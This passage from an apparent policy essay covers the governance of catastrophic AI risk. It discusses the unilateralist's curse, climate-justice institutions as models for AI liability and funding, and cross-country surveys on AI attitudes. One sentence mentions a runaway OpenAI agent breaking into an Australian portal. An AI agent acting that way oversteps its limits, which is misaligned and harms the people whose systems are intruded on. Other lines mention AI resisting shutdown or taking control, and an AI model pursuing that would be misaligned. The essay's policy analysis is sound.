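Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors first share their evidence and reasoning. This may settle some disagreements, but AI companies have trade secrets, governments have military secrets, and well-informed people can still disagree after long discussion.

An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It should consider what the project is probably worth if everybody else has decided against it, and require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the project's value to be above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least equal to the typical error. This would be hard for a company in a race, which would have to guess how many rivals faced the same choice and treat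 its own confidence as evidence of a mistake.

The remaining remedy is for each actor to defer to the group, even when it thinks the group is wrong. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines the next year. Following national law may not be enough for AI, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider a majority vote among everyone able to act.

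That electorate would suit frontier countries, and it may be biased. Countries that held back from building AI because they thought it too dangerous would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of including everyone affected, and of excluding a state that intends to ignore the result. Excluding such a state might be fair, but if it were the United States or China, the vote would no longer control the project that mattered.

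Some people think the curse does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that even Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Scientific progress has often depended on people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. A stronger reply for AI is that history includes only mistakes that someone survived, such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia, while a mistake with AI could kill everyone.

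## What climate justice does and does not offer as a model

Climate change, like the risk from AI, is a danger that a few countries did most to create and every country faces. Governments have argued over it for more than thirty years. Climate justice is the idea that the countries most responsible for climate change owe something to the people it hurts most. Diplomats and researchers now borrow its language and institutions for AI.

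The table shows the inequality behind the idea. Its figures for carbon dioxide from fuel, industry and land use come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel.

| Region | Share of carbon dioxide emitted, 1850–2019 | Share of people, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 23% | 5% |
| Europe | 16% | 8% |
| Eastern Asia, including China | 12% | 19% |
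| Africa | 7% | 17% |
| Southern Asia, including India | 4% | 24% |

The least developed countries have about 14% of the world's people but produced less than 0.4% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. They also have the least protection. The IPCC found that between 2010 and 2020, floods, droughts and storms killed people in highly vulnerable regions, including much of Africa and South Asia, at about 15 times the rate in the least vulnerable ones.

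### Who should pay

Under the *polluter pays* principle, each country contributes in proportion to the damage its emissions have done. Excusing all emissions before 1990 would still leave a large debt, because about 42% of the carbon dioxide that humans emitted up to 2019 dates from 1990 or later, after scientists had warned governments. This weakens the common objection that the people who burned coal in 1880 are dead and had no idea they were warming the planet.

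Under the *beneficiary pays* principle, a Briton who has never mined coal still owes something, because Victorian industry paid for railways and universities that Britons use today. But benefits are hard to trace, and industrialisation also produced vaccines and engines that help people in Bangladesh. Under the *ability to pay* principle, the richest countries contribute most, whatever they did in the past. This raises money from those who can spare it, but a country that cut its emissions early pays as much as an equally rich one that didn't.

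The philosopher Simon Caney combined these ideas in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005). He argued that people who have exceeded their fair share of emissions since 1990 should pay for the harm, and that the best-off should deal with what remains, such as the effects of earlier emissions.

Climate treaties use a similar mixture called *common but differentiated responsibilities*. Every country has duties that depend on its past and present emissions and on what it can afford. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the court called this a core guiding principle but added that it creates no new obligations by itself. The court also declined to apply "polluter pays" between states, because no climate treaty contains it.

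### From principles to money

The 1992 UN climate convention lists the developed countries that must take the lead in cutting emissions, and most of them must also give poorer countries financial help. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for developed countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, but who must provide finance still depends on the old division. China counts as a developing country, so it has no duty to pay, although it now emits more each year than any other country.

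In 2009 the developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that level in 2022, with $115.9 billion. At the 2024 talks in Baku, governments agreed on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Down To Earth's *Climate justice hangs in the balance* links this pledge to hopes of greater resilience in the global South. Much of the money is lent, so poorer countries must repay it. Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31* reports that loans made up nearly 89% of a $1.96 billion Philippine portfolio for climate and disaster risk.

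Money for disasters that have already happened took longer still. In 1991 Vanuatu, a Pacific state, proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of small islands facing rising seas. Industrialised countries would have had to pay into it, and each country's share of the payments would have been the average of its share of the group's income and its share of the group's emissions. A country with 30% of the income and 40% of the emissions would have paid 35% of the total. The formula followed an international agreement on liability for nuclear accidents.

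Rich countries rejected a compensation pool that they would have been obliged to pay into. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they specified that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. They agreed to create a fund for loss and damage only in 2022, and made contributions voluntary.

The next table draws on the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026) for the fund's income and on a UNFCCC overview for its starting budget. The figure for requests comes from Arasu's *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026), and the estimate of need comes from CVF-V20's *$250 Million Approved for Initial Phase of Loss and Damage Fund*.

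| Loss and damage fund | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges by 13 May 2026 | $822 million |
| Pledges under signed agreements | $592 million |
| Money paid in | $456 million |
| Budget for 2025 and 2026 | $250 million |
| Requests by October 2026 | about $2.8 billion |
| Estimated need in developing countries, 2025 alone | $395 billion |

In August 2026 a flood killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China. Eight weeks later, the board of the UN climate disaster fund provisionally set aside the fund's first grant, about $20 million for Nepal. That is less than half a percent of the $4.7 billion Nepal's government needs to rebuild. The grant still required final approval, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026).

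Only developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" can apply to the loss and damage fund. e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase* reports that the first grants mainly support national governments' responses, although activists had asked for community projects too. At least half of the starting budget goes to small islands and the least developed countries, so large, flood-prone countries such as Pakistan have to compete for the rest.

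At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, developing countries wanted faster payments and firmer duties to contribute. According to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), an advocacy group's account, the final text did not explicitly mention rapid payments and omitted even a line on the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

### How Vanuatu took the question to court

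In 2019, 27 law students in Port Vila, Vanuatu's capital, began urging Pacific governments to ask the International Court of Justice what countries owe one another over climate change. Vanuatu took up the cause in 2021 and spent 18 months winning support, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*. Tavdey, a Vanuatu climate diplomat, recounts the effort in *A united front*. The students formed a campaign group, and churches, opposition politicians and foreign partners joined the effort.

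In March 2023 the UN General Assembly requested the opinion without a vote, with 132 countries as co-sponsors. Vanuatu and its partners then ran writing workshops to help governments prepare evidence. The court received a record 91 written statements and heard from 96 states and 11 international organisations.

The judges gave their unanimous answer in July 2025. Some governments had argued that the duty to prevent harm abroad covers only pollution that passes directly from one country to another. The court disagreed and applied it to the whole climate system. It also made three points about enforcement that matter for AI:

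- Every state has a legal interest in the climate, so even a state that has suffered no damage can demand that another stop breaking its duties.
- The duty to stop applies whether or not the breach has caused harm.
- A state that wants compensation must prove its damage and show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link to another state's wrongful act.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) reports the US objection that the court had overreached into national energy policy. Vanuatu's partners on the resolution included the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Barbados, according to *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Vanuatu Prime Minister's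 Office, 2026).

The UN Secretary-General must now report on ways to improve compliance, but without implying that any country is responsible for a breach. Climate Rights International, in *UN* (2026), blames this restriction on governments that feared being named. The court's opinion also lacks specifics. Papadaki's *In a general manner* argues that the court's broad reading of the question moved it away from the responsibility of particular groups of states. Papadaki still thinks the opinion is useful because international lawyers are already building on it in work on reparations and due diligence.

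### Testing the comparison with AI

Several works on AI draw on climate institutions rather than climate justice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing AI's risks, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists it among the many bodies scholars have proposed as models. The moral argument appears in a UN text quoted in *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), which calls for a "new social contract for AI" to keep the risks from falling on the most vulnerable or on future generations, as those of climate change have.

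*The AI Risk Spectrum* draws both lessons and warnings from climate policy but argues that AI will be harder to govern, because it moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The point about diverse actors is true of the people who use and adapt AI models, but much less true of frontier development, which a handful of companies in two countries dominate.

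Greenhouse gases come from billions of vehicles, farms and power stations. The court found that every state adds to the danger, so even Kenya must eventually cut its emissions. Frontier AI has few developers, so an agreement on it could work with far fewer participants, though it would fail if either the United States or China refused to join.

Deciding who should pay is also easier for AI than for climate change. The two frontier countries create most of the risk, expect large gains and have the world's two largest economies, so they should pay under all of the principles. If AI's benefits spread widely, however, countries such as Nigeria would also owe a share under "beneficiary pays". An AI treaty should not copy the climate convention's list of developed countries, because that would exempt China from paying.

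Claims for climate justice can rest on measured damage. Within weeks of the Nepal flood, researchers found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside together. Each such disaster adds evidence. But an AI catastrophe might come without a smaller one first, and the UN's AI panel has declined to estimate its probability.

The court demanded strict precautions partly because science had "indisputably established" the climate risk. The government of a country developing frontier AI could argue that nobody has established the risk of AI catastrophe so firmly, which weakens the legal comparison. The best answer to that argument is the precautionary principle, which the court also accepted as a guide, but it leaves more room for dispute about what a government must do.

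Identifying who is responsible could be easier for AI harms than for climate damage. A climate claimant has to link a disaster to warming and then work out one country's share of the blame. Investigators may be able to trace a runaway agent to a single company, as OpenAI did when its agent broke into the Australian portal. But tracing a pathogen to a model that anyone could download would be much harder.

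Climate justice usually starts from the complaint that those who did least to cause the problem suffer most. That complaint wouldn't apply to human extinction caused by AI, which would kill Americans and Kenyans alike. A rich country can build sea walls and import food during a drought, but its wealth couldn't protect it from extinction. The injustice would instead lie in who gained from taking the risk and who had a say in it.

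The older complaint better fits lesser catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic that hit the poorest countries hardest, and climate policy is a more useful guide to such disasters. Climate justice theorists have rarely dealt with extinction, partly because they tend to assume that most countries will do their duty.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a country that stopped emitting tomorrow would leave a great deal of damage behind. By contrast, countries can still avoid all the harm from dangerous AI systems that nobody has built yet, so for AI a limit on risk is more valuable than a formula for sharing damages.

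Unlike Victorian mill owners, AI developers also cannot plead ignorance of the risk. Some AI company leaders have publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Even if they are wrong, they have chosen to impose what they regard as a serious risk on others.

The loss and damage fund pays people after they have been harmed, and extinction would leave no one to pay. If people survived but permanently lost control to AI, they would have no way to enforce a claim. A catastrophe that killed a third of humanity would leave many claimants, but their losses would exceed the wealth of any AI company and probably of any government. Because a developer could never pay more than it had, the prospect of owing compensation would do little to deter it.

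### Which tools could still work

The duty the court described, to stop unlawful conduct, does not depend on damage, so it applies to AI more easily than the right to compensation does. If the same reasoning held for AI, Barbados could demand, before anyone had died, that the United States end an unlawful failure to supervise a training run. But the court relied on every country's interest in shared natural resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Judges might well decide that every country has the same kind of interest in human survival, though they haven't yet done so.

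An advisory opinion could settle that question, and Vanuatu's campaign shows that a small country can get one. That opinion came 28 months after the request and about six years after the students first proposed it. If the General Assembly asked about AI in early 2027, the same pace would bring an opinion in mid-2029, after several new generations of models.

Developers could also pay in advance. A 0.01% risk of killing everyone means about 650,000 expected deaths outside the frontier countries. At a modest $1 million per death, developers would owe about $650 billion, or $100 for each person living there. That is more than twice all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. A fee that fell with the risk would give developers a strong reason to make their systems safer, as long as someone else estimated the risk.

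Vanuatu's 1991 formula could divide such a bill between the United States and China. The United States has about 83% of their combined AI computing power and roughly 60% of their combined GDP, so it would pay a little over 70%.

A promise to share future profits is easier for companies to accept. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit now to giving away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. This would apply the "beneficiary pays" principle before anyone knows who will benefit. It could bring a modest gain to some countries that would otherwise get none, but it offers them nothing if AI development ends in disaster.

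Ordinary insurance can cover smaller disasters, and insurers can charge careless developers more. The Caribbean's shared disaster insurance scheme pays within two weeks of a storm that exceeds an agreed strength, without waiting for a damage assessment. A similar policy could pay hospitals after an AI-assisted cyberattack, though how quickly it paid would depend on the trigger. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme paid its $196 million for Covid-19 only after the disease had spread around the world.

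*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, tries to extend liability to losses too large to insure. It proposes that courts award extra damages after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI break-in had a one in ten million chance of ending in human extinction. That is 820 expected deaths, or $820 million at $1 million per death, which is about the total pledged to the loss and damage fund. The proposal would make developers pay for the danger before a catastrophe, while courts could still collect the money, but judges would have to choose a probability that no expert can estimate with confidence.

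The climate model applies more easily to building shared safety capacity. The climate treaties require cooperation on finance, technology and training, and poorer countries need similar help with AI. Vaccine factories, disease monitoring and secure hospital computers would protect people from engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, and would be useful even without an AI catastrophe. They would offer little protection against a system that could resist all attempts to stop it, so they cannot replace safety work in the frontier countries.

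A coalition of countries exposed to AI risk would be harder to hold together than the alliance of small island states. Those islands gain nothing from rising seas, whereas many countries in an AI coalition would also hope to benefit from AI. They could more easily unite behind a request for information, emergency warnings and safety funding than behind a limit on AI training.

### Whether climate justice has delivered too little to copy

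Some of the sharpest criticism of the loss and damage fund comes from people who support its aims. Schalatek (2024) argues that it falls far short of what developing countries need and gives rich ones an excuse to leave such support out of new finance goals. An essay from the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, calls it a symbolic victory that may distract from redistributing wealth. An AI fund could do similar harm if companies pointed to their donations when asked to slow down.

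The money is also becoming less reliable. Arasu reports that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23% in 2025. The loss and damage fund received $661 million in pledges at its launch but only about $144 million over the next two years. Climate Funds Update (2026) calls its financial future "tenuous at best". At the Antalya talks, a separate fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change raised just $50.2 million. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing to it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*.

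Defenders can point out that a fund with some money is better than no fund. Maheshwar Dhakal, a Nepalese climate official, called the grant very small but welcomed it as a sign that the world could help vulnerable people in time. The court's opinion has also changed what governments can plausibly claim about their duties, though it has produced no compensation yet.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked much better than the climate treaties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes this to scientific consensus on the danger, substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial help that made joining attractive to developing countries. Governments could offer similar financial help to encourage countries to join an AI agreement. The other conditions are mostly missing, because experts disagree about the risk and no safe substitute yet offers all the expected benefits of frontier AI. Specialised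 systems might replace it for some tasks, such as drug discovery.

Both the climate funds and the ozone fund were meant to help poorer countries, but only the ozone fund was backed by a treaty that also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. An AI fund that relied on voluntary contributions would probably fare no better than the loss and damage fund. A compulsory fee on large training runs would be far more reliable, but at present only the governments of countries that host those runs could collect it.

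## What people in different countries say about AI's risks and benefits

Governments that want AI slowed down and governments that want more of it both claim to speak for their people. Since late 2024, five large international surveys on AI have covered about 150,000 people. Most questions were about how people feel about AI in their own lives. The published results don't show how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept, although much of the argument over frontier AI depends on that.

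Excitement about AI, worry about it, support for regulating it and willingness to accept a stated risk are different attitudes, and a person can have any combination of them. A nurse in Lagos might enjoy using a chatbot, worry about her daughter's job, want strict rules for AI companies and refuse to accept even a 1% chance of human extinction.

### The main international surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of the five surveys described here, it has the best samples, because Pew interviewed people by phone or at home in almost every country outside the United States and so reached people who are rarely online. Stanford HAI compiles results from the polling company Ipsos and the survey behind KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). GlobeScan's *Global Divide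 in AI Sentiment* covers Generation Z, people born roughly between the late 1990s and 2010. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll by Public First, a British research firm.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | March–April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Whether people agree with statements such as "AI products make me nervous" |
| Pew | January–June 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate American samples | Whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally |
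| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Whether people use and trust AI at work |
| GlobeScan | July–August 2025 | 31,960 people in 33 markets | How serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are |
| Public First | Published 2026 | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Whether AI will make society better or worse |

None of the five surveys includes a country that the World Bank classes as low-income. Nigeria, Kenya and India, the usual examples of poorer countries, are all lower-middle-income. The surveys therefore have no data from countries such as DR Congo or Malawi, where people have the least access to AI.

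### Where people worry most

Public First's results fit well with the usual summary that people in poorer and Asian countries are optimistic about AI and people in rich Western countries are worried. Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

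Ipsos found a similar pattern. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, over 80% of people expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more people were excited about AI than nervous about it. Across all 30 countries surveyed, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said the products made them nervous.

Pew's survey used better samples and found a less clear pattern. Across its 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were mostly concerned about AI, 16% were mostly excited and 42% felt both equally. No more than three in ten were mostly excited in any country. The table shows Pew's figures (Poushter and colleagues) beside GlobeScan's for selected countries.

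| Country | Mostly concerned (all adults) | Mostly excited (all adults) | See AI's dangers as "very serious" (Generation Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | 34% |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 30% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 24% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 23% |
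| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| China | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | 13% |

In the four rich English-speaking countries in Pew's survey, an average of 46% of people were mostly concerned about AI, compared with 33% in the other 12 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones. The average shares who were mostly excited were 11%, 18% and 16%, respectively. The survey thus clearly shows greater worry in rich English-speaking countries, but it does not show that poorer countries are especially optimistic. Indonesia tops many rankings of enthusiasm for AI, yet 14% of Indonesians were mostly excited, compared with 22% of Swedes.

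GlobeScan's results differ from Pew's on much of the rest. Italy ties for most worried in Pew's survey but is near the bottom of GlobeScan's list. India is second from the bottom in Pew's but ties for the top in GlobeScan's. Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two measures of worry is almost zero, so a country's place on one list doesn't help predict its place on the other.

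Part of the reason is that GlobeScan's figures cover only young people, who in most countries are less worried than older people. In Pew's survey, 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mostly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The questions also differ. Someone can be relaxed about AI in daily life and still call its dangers a very serious problem for the world, as many young Indians apparently do.

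### Income, knowledge and trust

A country's income predicts how much its people have heard about AI far better than how they feel about it. Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. That share was 53% in Japan and 12% in Kenya. But people in rich countries like Japan and South Korea are fairly calm about AI, while Brazilians are almost as worried as Americans despite being much poorer.

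Within a single country, excitement about AI is often more common among those who have heard a lot about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mostly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across countries, however, worry is slightly more common where more people have heard a lot. Greater familiarity therefore seems unlikely to make Americans enthusiastic about AI, and it might make Kenyans more worried as well as more excited.

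Trust in government explains the differences better. Across Pew's 25 countries, people tend to worry less about AI where more of them trust their own country to regulate it. The correlation is about −0.5, so trust could account for roughly a quarter of the differences in worry. Australia and Canada are exceptions, since about two thirds of people there trust their country to regulate AI but nearly half are mostly concerned about it. It is also unclear whether trust reduces worry. People who like AI may assume that their government will handle it well, and people who are content with how their country is run may feel better about both AI and its regulation.

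Expectations about work may also affect how people see AI. Stanford HAI reports that about two thirds of Americans and Canadians expect AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, India, Mexico, Japan and South Korea expect it to create more jobs than it destroys. This would explain why Japan and South Korea are calmer about AI than their incomes would suggest. It would also mean that much of the worry in North America is about wages and careers rather than catastrophe.

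### China and the United States

People in the two frontier countries, the United States and China, are near opposite ends of the scale in how they feel about AI. Americans are at or near the top of every ranking of worry. In China, 13% of Generation Z called AI's dangers very serious, a third of the American figure. Ipsos found that people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and 78% of Chinese respondents expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

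The Chinese figures need more caution than most. Pew did not survey China, and the online samples there leave out many older and rural people. The government has also made AI a national priority, so some people may hesitate to criticise AI in a survey. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully.

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the balance of positive over negative feeling about AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. In 11 of the 15 countries in the same poll, most people thought China was ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was, with most of the rest unsure or calling it even. Only 43% said it was extremely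 or very important for their country to lead, and among people under 30 the figure was 26%.

Pew also asked Americans how AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries. Of those surveyed, 51% expected the gap to widen, 7% expected it to narrow, 16% expected little difference, and 25% were unsure. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 62% expected it to widen. Americans therefore tend to doubt their government's claim that the rest of the world will share fully in the gains. However, poor countries could still gain a lot even if the gap widens, and Pew did not ask people in those countries this question.

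If the externality argument described public opinion, the people who expected to gain most from AI would be the most eager to develop it, and people who only shared the risk would be the most reluctant. Chinese opinion may fit this pattern, but American opinion clearly doesn't, which supports the suspicion that American leaders accept more risk than their voters would.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

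Across the countries in Pew's survey, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust varied widely between countries, as Poushter and colleagues' results for ten countries show.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the United States | Trust China | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
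| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% | 44% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% | 35% |
| Germany | 70% | 33% | 23% | 71% |
| France | 47% | 21% | 17% | 47% |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | 7% | 43% |

Nigerians and Kenyans trusted both the United States and China to regulate AI more than they trusted their own countries. This is some evidence against the assumption that people in exposed countries resent leaving decisions to the two frontier countries. It also weakens the argument that giving other governments a say would give their people one, since over half of Nigerians didn't express trust in Nigeria to regulate AI.

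These answers reflect countries' general reputations as much as opinions about AI. In every country outside the United States, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Most respondents probably didn't know that American law leaves most decisions about frontier models to the companies that develop them.

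Ipsos asked a slightly different question, whether people trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", and got some very different answers. In Argentina, 61% expressed trust in the Ipsos survey and 33% in Pew's. In Hungary, 33% did in the Ipsos survey and 56% in Pew's. Americans had the lowest trust in the Ipsos survey, at 31%, but in Pew's, at 44%, they ranked above Greeks, Argentines, Brazilians, Italians and Japanese. Comparisons between single countries are weak evidence when two surveys of the same country can differ by more than 20 points.

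### How wording changes support for regulation

In almost every country, most people favour some regulation of AI, especially when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 79% of people wanted companies to disclose their use of AI.

Questions that force a choice are more informative, but the results depend on the alternatives offered. A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting industries through regulation. Worldwide, 58% chose science and 41% chose regulation. Support for science was highest in Nigeria, at 71%. Majorities chose regulation in India (54%), South Africa (53%) and Ireland (52%), while most Americans chose science, so the ranking of countries is very different from rankings by how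 much people worry about AI.

Australians split 52% to 48% in favour of science on that question. In a University of Queensland survey, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because protecting an industry from competition is different from protecting people from harm. *UK Compass*, based on 2,774 British adults, found that the public chose safety over economic opportunity in all six policy trade-offs it tested, but these concerned matters such as copyright, child safety and health records.

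### Polls on extinction and pauses

Polls about AI and human extinction come mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries. It has two groups of questions on extinction, one covering a single country and the other covering two.

Australian results show how much the wording matters:

- Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found by text message that 25% thought AI presented a risk of extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023.
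- *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, on an earlier University of Queensland survey, found that about a third thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 50 years.
- In the same survey, eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both answer yes to Roy Morgan's question. The answer "moderately likely" is no more precise. People can also agree that something should be a priority without giving anything up, and some might never have thought of the danger before they were asked about it.

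Far fewer people mention AI as a threat to humanity when the survey question doesn't name it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

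The danger also does little to move people to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children worked best. But this finding is about campaigning, and people can find a risk unacceptable even if they would never protest against it.

Polls on pausing or banning advanced AI are easier to find in rich countries. Two thirds of Australians backed a six-month pause in early 2024. In January 2025, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of Britons would outlaw AI smarter than humans. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Campaigners paid for the British and American polls, and neither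 shows how long people would wait or what they would give up. A limited search found no poll on a pause, a ban on superintelligence or an AI treaty from any low- or middle-income country.

### The closest thing to a measured risk cutoff

In 2025, the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians what risk of catastrophe they would accept in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Half would refuse even a 1% risk, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), so the median respondent's cutoff was around 1%.

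That is much more cautious than Jones's model. In his baseline, living to 120 instead of 100 lowers the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.83%. With risk aversion of 2, welfare rises from 325 to about 356, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/356, or almost 9%, before counting any benefit from solving climate change. Australians may think, as Jones says many people do, that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of individual deaths. They may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or disliked the gamble itself.

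Eighty percent of Australians surveyed supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would accept a delay of 50 years. Both delays also increase welfare in Jones's model, assuming risk aversion of 2 and faster growth as the only benefit. Welfare is 324.6 if development goes ahead at once with a 5% risk, 334.8 if it waits ten years for the lower risk, and 326.6 if it waits 50 years. Waiting would look less attractive if AI also brought life-saving medicines.

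Noetel gives most attention to another result, that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. Noetel compares this with forecasters' estimates of catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous. This is weaker evidence than the other two answers, because people who ask for aviation-level safety haven't been told what trade-offs it would require, and a passenger who wants a safe flight can choose another airline. Noetel also argues for stronger AI laws, so leading with the most striking comparison is natural.

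The survey covered only Australia, a rich country where people already worry about AI more than in most others, so its 1% cutoff is a poor guide to the cutoff in Nigeria. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

### Who is missing from the samples

The KPMG survey found that over 80% of employees in India and Nigeria regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI notes that the survey's Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than the country's population, and that broader data show more AI use in richer countries. The survey team found that the differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. However, the sample includes nobody who is never online, and adjusting the results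 can't show what those people think. Ipsos and GlobeScan also rely on online samples.

Pew avoided that problem by interviewing people at home, but many of them had heard nothing about AI, including about half of Kenyans, 43% of Indonesians, and roughly a third of Indians, Nigerians and South Africans. Nine in ten Kenyans still said whether they were concerned or excited, so many of them must have formed an opinion during the interview. In India, by contrast, about a quarter gave no answer, which helps explain why so few Indians counted as concerned.

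People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, more so in some countries than in others. This affects the Ipsos results most, because people who agree with both statements can make a country look both excited and nervous. Pew avoids the problem by making people choose between the two. Translation makes countries harder to compare as well, since few languages have an exact match for the English "excited".

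### Whether the exposed majority objects

Pew's results change when countries are weighted by population, because India has about 45% of the population of the 24 countries surveyed outside the United States. With this weighting, about 27% of adults were mostly concerned about AI and 16% were mostly excited. About 53% trusted the United States to regulate AI, or 44% if India is excluded. On this evidence, most people outside the frontier countries are not objecting to what the United States is doing.

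People in countries that don't develop frontier AI haven't agreed to the risk of catastrophe from it. Someone who likes a translation app has expressed no view on a 5% chance of extinction, and half of Kenyans hadn't heard of AI, so they couldn't have an opinion on frontier AI. Many respondents to Public First's poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media, but the poll doesn't show what they would give up to prevent it.

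The argument that frontier countries take too much risk depends on what people stand to lose, so it can hold even if those people aren't worried. But campaigners who claim to speak for a worried global majority have little evidence that one exists, and governments that cite their people's optimism as a reason to go faster are also short of evidence. Argentina's president promises not to regulate AI pre-emptively, but three times as many Argentines are mostly concerned about AI as are mostly excited.

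### A question that would measure it

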